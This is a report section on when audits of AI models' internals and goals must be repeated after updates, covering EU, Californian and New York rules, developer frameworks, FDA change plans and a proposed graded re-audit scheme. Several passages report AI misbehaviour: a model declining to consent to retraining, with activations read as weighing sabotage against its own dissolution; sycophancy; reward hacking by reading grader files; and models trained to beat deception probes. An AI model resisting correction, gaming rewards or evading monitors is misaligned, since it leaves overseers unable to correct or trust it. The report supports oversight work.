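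In a simulated conversation about retraining, Mythos 5 declined to consent but said that it would not sabotage anything. Descriptions of its activations at the same moment included "weighing sabotage to avoid its own dissolution of awareness". Anthropic warned against taking this as the model's real attitude, because the conversation was about the model's autonomy and the decoder may have picked up that theme without the model having adopted it. The model's behaviour elsewhere showed no serious resistance. An auditor who repeated this reading on every checkpoint would learn how often such phrases appear and whether they are becoming more common, but not whether any checkpoint wanted to avoid retraining.

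## What laws, company policies and proposals require when a model changes

If auditors can't repeat a full audit for every release, someone has to decide which changes require one. A few laws and company policies already contain rules for this, though they were written for risk assessments in general and not for interpretability audits. A rule can depend on a date (assess the model once a year), an event (assess it before release) or a measurement (assess it when a number passes a limit). The developer usually decides whether the condition has been met. It knows the most about an update, but it also has the most to lose if an assessment delays that update.

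### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes such risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice from July 2025, describes one way to meet these duties. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers may also show compliance by other means, and the Commission can enforce the duties from 2 August 2026.

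A developer that signs the code must assess a model's risks before putting it on the market and send a Model Report to the EU's AI Office. In the report, the developer must explain why the risks are acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. A careful auditor would attach a similar list to a finding about a model's goals.

The developer must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. The code gives five examples:

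- One of the listed conditions has come about.
- The model's capabilities, propensities or affordances (roughly, what it has access to and can act on) have changed materially or will do so, for example through further post-training, new tools or more computing power per answer.
- People use the model, or build it into other systems, in materially different ways.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
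- New developments cast serious doubt on the earlier evaluations or materially improve evaluation methods.

The code names post-training explicitly. It also covers some changes to how a model is served, such as giving it new tools, which a developer can do without changing the weights. The last example can require an update even when the model hasn't changed. For instance, if researchers found a reliable way to read a model's goals from its activations, developers would arguably have to reassess models already in service.

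Under the code, a developer that deliberately changes a model in a way that requires an updated assessment must finish that assessment before users get the changed version. When something else triggers the update, the developer has a "reasonable amount of time". It does not have to repeat the parts of the old assessment that are still appropriate.

Developers must also send an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip it if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed, if a more capable model will follow in less than a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model.

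Whether a routine post-training update requires a new assessment depends on the word "materially". The code sets no numerical threshold, and the developer makes the first judgement. OpenAI expected its April 2025 update to GPT-4o to have a fairly subtle effect, so under this rule it would probably have released the update without a new assessment and reconsidered only after users complained. An assessment might also not have covered sycophancy. The four risks that every signatory must consider are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. Sycophancy would more likely fall under a broader list of examples, which includes risks to public mental health.

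Between full assessments, the code requires developers to run "lighter-touch" evaluations at trigger points they choose themselves, such as a period of time, an amount of training compute or a stage of development. If the results look bad, the developer must widen the assessment. These evaluations could catch a change that the developer had wrongly considered immaterial, as long as one of them measures a property that the change affected.

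### The exemption for similar models

The "similarly safe or safer" exemption could cover many updates. A model qualifies, for a given risk, if it meets three conditions compared with a reference model:

1. The developer doesn't foresee any materially different way in which the risk could arise.
2. The model scores no higher than the reference on lightweight benchmarks of capability, apart from negligible or harmless increases.
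3. There are no known differences that the developer could reasonably expect to increase the risk materially, and no other reasonable grounds to believe that it has increased.

A model that qualifies needs no independent external evaluation for that risk. If it qualifies for every risk, the six-monthly report is unnecessary too.

For an audit of goals, the second condition offers little protection. An update could make a model more inclined to hide its mistakes from users without changing its benchmark scores, because the benchmarks measure what the model can do. The third condition does cover propensities, but a developer that hasn't looked for new ones doesn't know of any difference. The code calls for a wide safety margin to allow for such uncertainty, but again the developer sets the margin.

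A model released after the code can serve as a reference model only if it has been through the full assessment. This makes it hard for a developer to compare each release only with the one before it and let small changes add up unnoticed. But any model on the market before the code appeared can serve without that assessment, provided that the developer knows it well enough and has no reason to think its risks unacceptable. An update could then pass because it resembles a model that nobody has examined closely.

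Under the code, at least 20 business days, or four weeks, is appropriate for most evaluations. A developer that released models as often as Google released its latest Flash models would have to overlap its full assessments to give each one four weeks.

### Companies that modify someone else's model

Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, a model from another company. Under the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models, also from July 2025, a company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of a new model, with a provider's duties, if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 10^25 operations. If the original developer keeps training its own model, the guidelines treat the result as the same model, so the rules on updating the report apply.

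Anyone with the training records can check whether an update crosses the compute threshold. But the threshold measures only the amount of training, and a small amount can change a model's dispositions. Wang and colleagues made GPT-4o broadly misaligned by training it on only 6,000 wrong answers, which takes far less than a third of the original compute.

When a company builds a product on someone else's model without retraining it, the supplier decides when that model changes. Facchini points out that the AI Act still requires the company to monitor the product for its entire lifetime if it is a high-risk system, such as a hiring tool. On Facchini's reading, the Act sets no notice period for changes to the model. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* does commit developers to keeping their model documentation up to date, so the company may be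 able to find out about a change afterwards.

### California's "substantially modified" models

*California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It takes effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Its stricter provisions cover developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

The main trigger is the deployment of a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. A large developer must publish a transparency report no later than the day of deployment. The report summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as the report.

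The law does not define "substantially modified". Each large developer must describe, in a published framework, how it decides when a model has changed enough to require a new report. This gives the developer wide discretion, but it must comply with its own framework, must not make materially false or misleading statements about doing so, and must publish and justify any material change to the framework within 30 days. A developer that defined every round of reinforcement learning as a substantial modification would be bound by that definition. But it could instead define the term only by gains in dangerous capabilities, in which case a routine update that changed only the model's goals would not require a report.

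Updates can also bring a model under the law, because the threshold of 10^26 operations includes those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and uses 4 × 10^24 on each update. The third update raises the total from 9.8 × 10^25 to 1.02 × 10^26, which is over the threshold.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, in a single incident. One of the ways it lists for this to happen is a model evading the control of its developer or user, so a hidden goal could be relevant. The law also requires developers to report certain incidents to the state within 15 days, including when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic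 risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. An auditor would want to examine the model again after such an incident, but SB 53 requires only the report.

### Audits that last a year

California's SB 53 left out the annual third-party audits that an earlier bill, SB 1047, had contained. But Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028.

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers who use automated tools in hiring to commission an annual independent bias audit. Facchini notes that the result serves as evidence for up to a year. The rule is simple to apply because nobody has to judge whether the tool has changed. But if the provider replaces the underlying model the day after the audit, the employer can keep using the old result for almost twelve months.

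Facchini's own test involved investment decisions, which the New York law doesn't cover, but it gives an idea of what can happen in that time. A year after the September 2025 test, providers had retired two of the four models. A third was no longer available through the same route, and the fourth gave a different pattern of answers under its old name.

### Company frameworks

Some of the most exact triggers for reassessment are in developers' own safety frameworks. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 called for a comprehensive assessment once a model had at least four times the effective compute of the last one assessed, or once six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better methods. In its May 2024 framework, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models for every sixfold increase in effective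 compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Both companies have since revised these documents, so the figures are examples of this kind of rule and may not reflect current practice.

Such a rule limits how many updates can accumulate without a new assessment, but it does not stop any particular update. GPT-4o was updated about every ten weeks. At that pace, a six-month limit would have required an assessment at roughly every third update, and a three-month limit at every second one. Since small changes can add up, such a limit is more useful than judging each update separately. But the sycophantic update could easily have been one that needed no assessment.

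OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 relies more on judgement. It applies to new frontier models, to changes in deployment that make an earlier assessment no longer reasonably applicable, and to incremental updates that bring unexpectedly large gains in capability. As far as anyone has reported, the update that made GPT-4o more flattering brought no such gain, so it would not have met this last condition. In all three frameworks, the developer decides whether the trigger has been met.

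### Medical AI and changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faced a similar problem with medical software that manufacturers want to keep retraining. Normally, a significant change to a medical device requires a new submission to the FDA. Since 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes covered by the plan without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan.

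Under guidance the FDA finalised in December 2024, a plan has three parts. The first describes the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The second is a protocol for collecting data, retraining the software, testing the result and releasing the update. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how the changes could affect one another.

For a program that looks for signs of stroke on brain scans, the plan might allow retraining on images from new types of scanner. The manufacturer could release the new version under the plan as long as it still found at least 95 percent of the strokes in a fixed set of test images and raised no more false alarms than before. Teaching the program to look for tumours as well would fall outside the plan and could require a new submission.

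This approach is attractive for AI audits because the regulator and the manufacturer agree on the triggers before anyone knows the result of an update, so a developer under time pressure can't decide afterwards that a change was too small to matter. Routine updates can continue while the regulator concentrates on the unusual ones.

The comparison is imperfect, however. A stroke program has one intended use, and doctors can establish with reasonable confidence which patients had a stroke. An auditor has no comparable way to establish a commercial model's goals. The plan also has to describe changes beforehand. A developer can describe the training it intends to do, but often not what the model will learn from it, as OpenAI found with its April update. Finally, the FDA can keep a device off the market, whereas SB 53 requires developers to publish reports but does not require the state to approve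 the model.

A change control plan could still work for the narrower parts of an interpretability audit. For example, a developer and an auditor could agree in advance to keep using an old probe that detects harmful requests as long as its accuracy on new labelled prompts stays above a set threshold. They could not yet write an equally meaningful test for the claim that a model has no hidden goal.

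### Certificates with conditions

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a system in which independent auditors with access to confidential information check developers' claims about safety and security. They expect that some audit conclusions could become misleading within days or weeks, and therefore want to match the frequency of each check to how fast its subject changes:

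- Auditors examine slow-moving matters, such as governance and safety culture, once or twice a year.
- Training runs, releases, post-training and incidents can each trigger a review.
- Automated monitoring continuously covers the fastest-moving matters, such as the behaviour of the API and changes in configuration.

Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and the way users reach the model. It would also define which changes count as material. After a material change, the certificate would be flagged or downgraded until an auditor had reviewed it. A claim about a concept direction could list the hash of the weights as a condition, and would then lapse the next time the weights changed. A claim about what users can obtain from the model could also depend on the filters.

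Of the proposals discussed here, this one is the clearest about routine post-training, which it treats as a possible reason for a review. A material change is again hard to define. Financial auditors have established thresholds for this, but Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AI auditors have no consensus yet, even on how large a change in capability should require a new certificate. They want developers to tell auditors about upcoming changes, but also warn auditors against overreacting. An audit that lapsed after every harmless update would soon be of little practical use.

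### Audits inside the company

An internal audit function is a group within a company that checks its controls and reports directly to the board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares audits at three levels: governance, technical systems such as access controls, and the model itself. Findings about governance stay valid longest, followed by those about technical systems and then those about the model. Audits of the model are also the most expensive and interfere most with releases.

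Gomez and colleagues regard annual audits as the professional baseline, but think reviews every three or six months are better for models and fast-changing controls when the stakes justify the burden. They suggest auditing more often after a safety incident, an unexpected gain in capability or the crossing of a preset threshold. They do not list ordinary post-training as a reason to audit more often. For unexpected events, they recommend quick, limited reviews that take six to eight weeks.

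Even these reviews can take nearly as long as the time between model releases, or longer. An eight-week review that began when Claude Opus 4.8 came out on 28 May 2026 would have ended on 23 July, the day before Anthropic released Opus 5. A six-week review of Gemini 3.7 Flash would have ended more than three weeks after the model's successor appeared.

An internal team can do interpretability work without taking the model's weights and activations, which are among the most sensitive things a developer owns, outside the company's security systems. But outsiders may trust the team's findings less, so Gomez and colleagues favour an internal head of audit who can bring in external specialists.

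### Advice for organisations that use models

Facchini advises organisations that rely on a model they can't control to use a fixed version where the provider offers one, and to record which model answered each request. Facchini also advises them to treat a deprecation notice, a redirect or a changed fingerprint as a reason for a new audit, not as a routine IT matter. A fingerprint is a code that some providers return to identify the system behind an answer. Finally, Facchini recommends keeping the exact prompts and scoring rules, so that organisations can tell a change in the model from a change in their own test.

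Outsiders can observe these triggers, so an organisation need not rely on the developer's opinion of whether a change is material. Many updates will produce no such signal, though. When GPT-4o was updated in ChatGPT in April 2025, users would have seen no deprecation notice or redirect, because the name stayed the same. Facchini therefore also wants regulators to require providers to announce changes and to identify the model version in every response. Another suggestion is to audit a whole class of models instead of one, so that evidence about a shared bias still applies after one model is replaced.

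The rules and proposals compare as follows:

| Rule or proposal | Trigger | Who decides that it has been met | Does it cover a routine post-training update? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Event, plus a date every six months | Developer | Only if the change is material |
| EU guidelines on modified models | Measurement of compute | Company that modifies the model | Rarely |
| SB 53 | Event | Developer, by its own published criteria | Only if those criteria include it |
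| Local Law 144 | Date | Nobody needs to, since the date is fixed | No |
| Anthropic and Google DeepMind, 2024 | Measurement of compute or accumulated fine-tuning | Developer | Once enough has accumulated |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Event or gain in capability | Developer | Only with an unexpectedly large gain |
| FDA change control plans | Event, with measurements agreed beforehand | Manufacturer, under a plan the FDA has approved | New submission only if the change falls outside the plan |
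| Brundage and colleagues | Date, event or measurement, depending on the claim | Auditor, using criteria in the certificate | It can trigger a review |
| Gomez and colleagues | Date, event or measurement | Head of internal audit, with the board's approval of the plan | Not by itself |
| Facchini | Event | Organisation that uses the model | Only if the provider announces it or the fingerprint changes |

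### Whether any rule requires looking inside the model

None of the laws described above expressly requires a developer to examine a model's internals before the first release or after an update. SB 53 lets the developer set the assessment method in its own framework. Local Law 144 concerns the outcomes of hiring tools, and an FDA plan can rely entirely on performance tests.

The EU code comes closest to requiring an interpretability audit. Developers must consider propensities such as misalignment with human intent, power-seeking and harmful resistance to having goals changed, much the same things such an audit looks for. Evaluation teams must also have adequate access to the model, including its activations "as appropriate". However, the code's examples of evaluation methods, such as question sets, benchmarks, red teaming and simulations, don't include probes or sparse autoencoders. A developer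 can therefore assess a model's propensities entirely through its behaviour.

The proposals go somewhat further. Brundage and colleagues treat generous API access as the minimum, but they think higher levels of assurance will probably require access to weights and activations or permission to modify the model. Gomez and colleagues consider technical information, including weights and evaluation results, essential for auditing the model itself. They say that if a developer withholds this information, the auditors should state that they can offer only limited assurance.

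The EU code requires evaluations to be at least state of the art, so it could become stricter without any change to its text. If reading a model's internals became clearly better than prompting at finding hidden goals, a developer that relied on prompts alone would struggle to claim that it met this standard. At present, such a developer could cite AuditBench, where prompting did best.

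## Choosing the events that require a new audit

The rules described so far leave most decisions about reassessment to developers, so an auditor has to write the re-audit triggers into the audit before anyone knows what the next update will do. Outdated findings remain in use if the triggers are too loose, while triggers that are too strict raise costs and cause what Gomez and colleagues call "assurance fatigue" in the audited teams.

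The auditor also has to decide whether an audit still counts when nobody knows if an update mattered. Most AI governance documents have no expiry conditions, so people treat them as valid indefinitely. Under DO-330, aviation's standard for qualifying software tools, a listed change invalidates the old approval unless the applicant shows that it still holds. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) recommends the same default for AI governance documents. It also recommends that each document name the events that end its validity, a maximum period, and the person who must start the review. Facchini also puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that an old audit result is still valid. This default is safer for claims about goals, because an update can change a goal without any visible sign.

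### What each trigger catches and misses

| Trigger | Catches | Misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Unreported changes, eventually | Anything that happens between two dates | Predictable, but wasted if nothing has changed |
| Any change of weights | Every retraining, however small | New tools, filters and prompts | Very high if each change requires a full audit |
| A new kind of training | New rewards and data, before release | Habits that an unchanged recipe produces | Low, but requires the developer's records |
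| Measured drift beyond a bound | Gradual changes in known properties | Properties that nobody measures | Moderate, and mostly automatic |
| An incident or unexpected behaviour | Problems that have become visible | Dispositions that stay hidden | The harm that has already happened |
| New tools, memory or autonomy | New situations for the same weights | Retraining | Fairly low, because the old probes still work |

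Experts disagree about whether reassessments should follow a fixed schedule. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) generally thought that substantive changes, not just the calendar, should trigger updates to risk models. A fixed schedule is too slow when a lot is changing and wastes effort when little is. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises a developer for relying partly on noticing new capabilities, because by the time somebody notices a jump, it may already be too large for the safeguards. Frequent tests on a fixed schedule don't depend on anyone noticing a jump first.

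Some evidence suggests that logged events are not enough. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) followed an AI agent that conducts job interviews, using human ratings of 2,611 recordings from March to August 2026. The agent's reliability changed materially between logged releases. After about five weeks without a new evaluation, the uncertainty about its current reliability was as large as the biggest change observed at any release. The five-week figure is imprecise because it depends on a few sudden changes, and it concerns interview quality, not the agent's goals. But a firm that re-evaluated the agent only after logged releases would have missed real changes, so setting a date for the next audit is a useful backstop.

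A change in the model's weights is easy to verify when the developer provides a hash. It is a poor trigger for a full audit because even a single training step on a harmless conversation changes the weights, but it works well as a trigger for a less extensive check.

Auditors can respond to a new kind of training before it produces a new model. A new reward signal, a new source of data, and training on the audit's own readings all deserve attention. If a developer rewards a model for scoring low on an auditor's deception probe, a low score is no longer good evidence of honesty. A transfer test might not reveal this, because the probe could still work on the labelled test prompts. The auditor would need to run a new audit using readings that played no part in training, so auditors have good reason to keep some probes from the training team.

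Requiring a new audit when a model gets a new reward can also miss changes in behavior. Composer's habit of asking questions instead of making risky edits came from a quirk in a reward that was apparently already in use. The rule would not have required an audit when the habit appeared, only later, when Cursor changed the reward to fix it.

Measured drift can serve as a trigger for a new audit, but average scores can conceal it. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) compares versions of two open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Results changed reliably on 21 percent of benchmark questions after a minor update to Llama, and on 28 percent after a new generation of Qwen. The changes included both gains and losses, so the average score showed only the net difference. Asking each question once missed 42 percent of the questions with reliable changes. Auditors should therefore set limits on drift for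 individual prompts or small groups of prompts, and sample each prompt at least three times.

They also need to know how much a reading varies when nothing has changed. In Facchini's investment test, GPT-5.6 Sol's preference for founders from elite universities fell from a Cohen's d of 0.34 to 0.17 within five weeks. But within the September run, it had risen from 0.27 in the first half to 0.42 in the second, which would have set off an alarm if the bound were 0.1. Facchini attributes the later fall to instability rather than drift.

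The people who grade the answers can also cause apparent drift. In the study by Zhang and Esposito, two reviewers differed by 0.79 standard deviations on the same batches of interviews, while the agent improved by only 0.53 over the whole period. When the stricter reviewer joined, the raw scores seemed to level off. Replacing the language model that grades an audit's transcripts could have the same effect.

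An incident is the strongest evidence that an audit missed something, but it comes late. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) adds a second trigger for a new audit, attack methods that researchers discover after the audit, and recommends that auditors retest the problem once the developer has fixed it. Neither trigger helps with a hidden goal that never causes a recognisable incident.

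Giving a model new tools, memory or autonomy does not change its concept directions, so the auditor can reuse the old probes. But claims about when a concept is active, and what it makes the model do, may no longer hold in the new situations, for example when the model can execute commands or recall earlier conversations. The auditor therefore has to run the probes in those situations.

### A graded scheme

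No single trigger is good enough, but several can start checks of different depths. The scheme below is this report's own synthesis and nobody has tested it, though parts of it have precedents. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) recommends weighing the information from an evaluation against its burden, and suggests starting with minimally intrusive tests that need few resources. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a format for reporting evaluations, calls for predefined triggers and a process to follow when one occurs.

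| Step | When it runs | Result that leads to the next step | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Identity check | Daily | The hash has changed, or an outside alarm repeats and the developer provides no hash | All claims about the weights |
| 2. Transfer test | For every new set of weights | A reading passes its bound, or the kind of training is new | Claims that a direction represents a concept |
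| 3. Model diffing | After step 2, and for one in ten updates that passed it | A difference affects behaviour that the audit covers, or nobody can explain it | Claims about goals, with less confidence than before |
| 4. Full audit | After step 3 | None | A new set of claims and a new baseline |

The auditor should go straight to a full audit if an incident contradicts the old findings, the model is trained on the audit's own readings, or the maximum period ends. If the weights are the same but the tools, filters or system prompt have changed, the auditor repeats only the parts of the audit that depend on what changed.

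An update that passes the transfer test may still have added a goal that no old probe covers. Claims about goals are therefore provisional after any change to the weights, until model diffing or a full audit renews them. Anyone who relies on the audit should be able to see which claims are provisional. The one in ten updates selected at random show how often step 2 misses an important change that model diffing can detect.

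Each step needs a limit on false alarms as well as on the loss of AUC. All eight successor models that Tsatsos tested would have passed a limit of 0.05 on the loss of AUC, but on the distilled models the old threshold flagged many more harmless prompts than before.

Many small updates can add up to a large change even if each stays below a bound, so steps 2 and 3 compare every new checkpoint with the last one that received a full audit. This catches gradual change only in the properties being measured, which is another reason to set a maximum period between full audits.

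Only the developer knows whether the kind of training is new. An auditor could require a record before each training run, listing the reward signals, their relative weighting, the data sources and any use of the audit's readings. The developer could not then reclassify an awkward change as routine. If the record is missing, the training should count as new. Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend, for audits in general, that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as they do in other industries. By tracking the model's log-probabilities, outsiders can partly check whether the developer has reported every update.

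### Urgent fixes

Audits must not delay urgent safety fixes. Anthropic says it will start deploying preliminary mitigations for the most severe ways of bypassing its safeguards as soon as it has confirmed their severity. Waiting three days for an audit would prevent that immediate response.

A developer could release such a fix provisionally, with a deadline for the audit, perhaps two weeks, and a plan for rolling back if the audit fails or doesn't finish in time. An ordinary rollback would restore the flaw, so the developer has to prepare an alternative, such as the old weights behind a stricter filter or a service without the affected function. If a filter or a new system prompt can solve the problem, it has the advantage of leaving the audited weights unchanged.

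The deadline has to be binding. Otherwise developers could label ordinary updates as urgent and postpone every audit.

### Evidence for the bounds

No one has validated any bound against later misbehaviour, so a limit of 0.05 on AUC is a guess about which changes matter.

To test a bound, researchers would need many updates with readings taken before release, and a reliable record of which updates later caused misbehaviour. Suppose they want to show, with 95 percent confidence, that a bound misses fewer than one in ten harmful updates. If it really missed one in ten, the chance that it would catch 29 harmful updates in a row is

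0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047

so 29 harmful updates without a miss would be just enough. If one update in 50 is harmful (an invented rate), researchers would have to follow about 1,450 updates. At GPT-4o's pace of one every ten weeks, this would take almost 280 years. Composer could produce that many in ten months, but nobody can be sure that its harmful updates would all come to light.

Testing with planted goals is more practical. Researchers could update models with known hidden goals in realistic ways, so that some goals change and others don't, and see which changes the bounds detect. They would also need to test many harmless updates to measure how often the bounds raise false alarms. The results would apply most directly to goals like the planted ones, but using them would still be better than choosing a number by intuition.

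### An example with costs

Whether a full audit is worth doing depends on how likely the update is to matter, how much harm it would do if it did, and how soon someone would notice without an audit. The numbers in this example are invented, except the audit's success rate, which is the best result from AuditBench.

A full audit before release costs €100,000, including the cost of the delay. If an update has introduced a harmful disposition, it does €200,000 of damage a day, and users take 30 days to discover it. The audit finds the problem with a probability of 0.58, in which case the developer fixes it before release. If p is the chance that the update is harmful, the expected benefit of the audit is

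p × 0.58 × €200,000 × 30 = p × €3,480,000

The audit is worth its cost if p is above 100,000 / 3,480,000, or about 2.9 percent. If users would notice the problem within three days, as OpenAI did with the sycophantic GPT-4o, the threshold rises to about 29 percent. Full audits are therefore most valuable for problems that would otherwise go unnoticed for a long time.

Now suppose that a transfer test and model diffing together cost €5,000, and that they flag 80 percent of harmful updates and 10 percent of harmless ones. The developer pays for a full audit only when they flag something. With p = 0.02, they flag 11.4 percent of all updates, and 14 percent of the flagged updates are harmful. The table shows the expected benefit per update minus the expected cost, assuming that the full audit works equally well on all harmful updates:

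| Chance that the update is harmful | Full audit every time | Full audit only after a flag |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | −€30,400 | €39,280 |
| 10% | €248,000 | €256,400 |
| 20% | €596,000 | €527,800 |

For routine updates, it is better to start with cheap checks. Once the chance that an update is harmful exceeds about 11 percent, the losses from problems these checks miss outweigh the savings, so the developer should go straight to a full audit. This is why the cheap checks should be skipped after an incident. The 11 percent threshold rests on assumed numbers and could be very different with real ones, especially since nobody knows how many harmful product updates the cheap checks would flag.

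The calculation also assumes that the developer acts on what the audit finds. Zhang and Esposito prove for their model that an evaluation has no value if no repair can depend on its result. If the developer would keep serving the audited model whatever the audit found, the audit has no value in this sense, though customers who can switch to another model might still benefit.

Their model also gives a way to choose the maximum period between audits. If an audit costs c, and the expected weekly loss from relying on old evidence grows by g every week, then auditing every h weeks costs on average

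c / h + g × h / 2

per week. This is lowest at h = √(2c / g). With c = €100,000 and an invented g of €2,000, the best interval is ten weeks. If the model changes so fast that g is €8,000, it falls to five. The formula assumes steady drift and an audit with little measurement error. Sudden changes fit it badly, so it can only set the backstop.

### Four updates under the scheme

The April 2025 update of GPT-4o would have failed step 2 before release, regardless of the probe results, because it added a reward signal based on users' ratings. OpenAI says it is always experimenting with new signals, so this rule might have required model diffing for most of its updates, which seems manageable at five major updates a year.

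Nobody knows whether a reading of the model's internals would have shown the sycophancy. OpenAI has not published a comparison of internal readings for this update, and Wang and colleagues tested their persona features only on much narrower training. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and says it will treat behavioural problems as reasons to block a launch.

After the rollback, a matching hash would have been enough to restore the old audit's claims about the weights.

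When Google redirected requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash, the identity check would have failed for everyone using the old name. That wouldn't necessarily have required a new audit, because customers could have switched to the report on 3.8 Flash if auditors had examined that model when it came out in September. Otherwise, the claims about 3.7 Flash would have lapsed for these customers, who can't continue to step 2 themselves because they have no access to the weights.

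Customers would still have to repeat their own behavioural tests. In Facchini's tests, the preference for elite founders rose from 0.41 in 3.7 Flash in September to 0.61 in 3.8 Flash in October, and the preference for female founders rose from 0.25 to 0.47. Facchini ran each model only once, so some of the difference could be chance, but carrying the old figures over would still be careless.

Claude Fable 5 returned in July 2026 with a new filter and, as far as outsiders can tell, the same weights. If Anthropic confirmed with a hash that the weights were unchanged, the audit's claims about concept directions and goals would remain valid. The auditor would need only to repeat the tests of what users can obtain and measure how often Claude Opus 4.8 answers in place of Fable 5. In a similar exercise, researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old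 and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

Composer is the hardest case because Cursor could release up to 14 newer checkpoints during a three-day full audit. Cursor could automate the identity check and a short transfer test for every checkpoint, run model diffing once a day and after every change to the reward, and commission a full audit every few weeks. Claims about Composer's goals would still be provisional almost all the time. Customers who need more certainty would have to ask Cursor for a fixed checkpoint.

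The number of comparisons could grow because Jackson and colleagues are exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations or types of work. If each version had its own weights, each would have to be compared with the audited checkpoint. Jackson and colleagues also expect future agents to return to the user only every few hours or less often. Such sessions would give the model more autonomy, which is itself a trigger for a new audit.

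### Auditing the training process instead

Composer's training process presumably changes far less often than its weights, so an auditor might prefer to examine the process rather than individual checkpoints. The auditor would check the rewards, the data and the sessions that earned high rewards, and verify that the developer trained the model the way it claims.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning in post-training, explains that checking the reward alone is not enough, because a model that exploits a flaw in the reward scores higher and so appears to be improving. The guide recommends logging every attempt in full and auditing what the model did.

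*Avalon-M1* (2026) describes such audits during a model's training in 147 environments. The researchers examined 10,000 to 100,000 sessions every one to three days. They looked for attempts to read the grader's files, commands that searched a project's version history beyond the current task, and large groups of sessions with exactly the same score, which usually means that a constant answer earns points. For the three best sessions in each environment, they rebuilt the work that had earned the reward and checked what it did. An audit like this might have found Composer's invalid tool calls early, but only if it had included the examples that Cursor was discarding.

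An outside auditor also has to know that the records are genuine. In an early method called proof-of-learning, the developer saves checkpoints and the data used between them so that a verifier can repeat parts of the training. According to *SciCheck* (2026), later research showed that a dishonest developer can fabricate records that pass this check with less computation than honest training takes.

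Newer methods make cheating harder, but they have been tested only at small scale. In *ReplayAudit* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for 100 steps, sealing the records as they went. They falsified two of the reported measurements and skipped one update. A verifier replayed a selection of the steps and rejected the run in about 145 seconds, compared with 363 for the training. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) combines quick behavioural fingerprints of the model with occasional replays. This method can also establish whether particular data was used in training, which might help an auditor check that nobody had trained on the audit's test prompts. It was tested only on models with up to 2 billion parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of Composer's base model.

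Even a perfect record of the training shows only what the developer rewarded, and the model may have learned something else. Each change in OpenAI's April update looked beneficial by itself, and a process audit could have approved all of them. An auditor who found bad car advice in a training set would have objected to it, but probably wouldn't have predicted that the model would start recommending bank robbery. A process audit also misses any disposition the model had before the training, such as one that Composer might have inherited from Kimi K2.5.

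For these reasons, a process audit can't replace examining checkpoints. It can improve the estimate of p in the cost example and so help auditors choose which of Composer's many checkpoints to examine.
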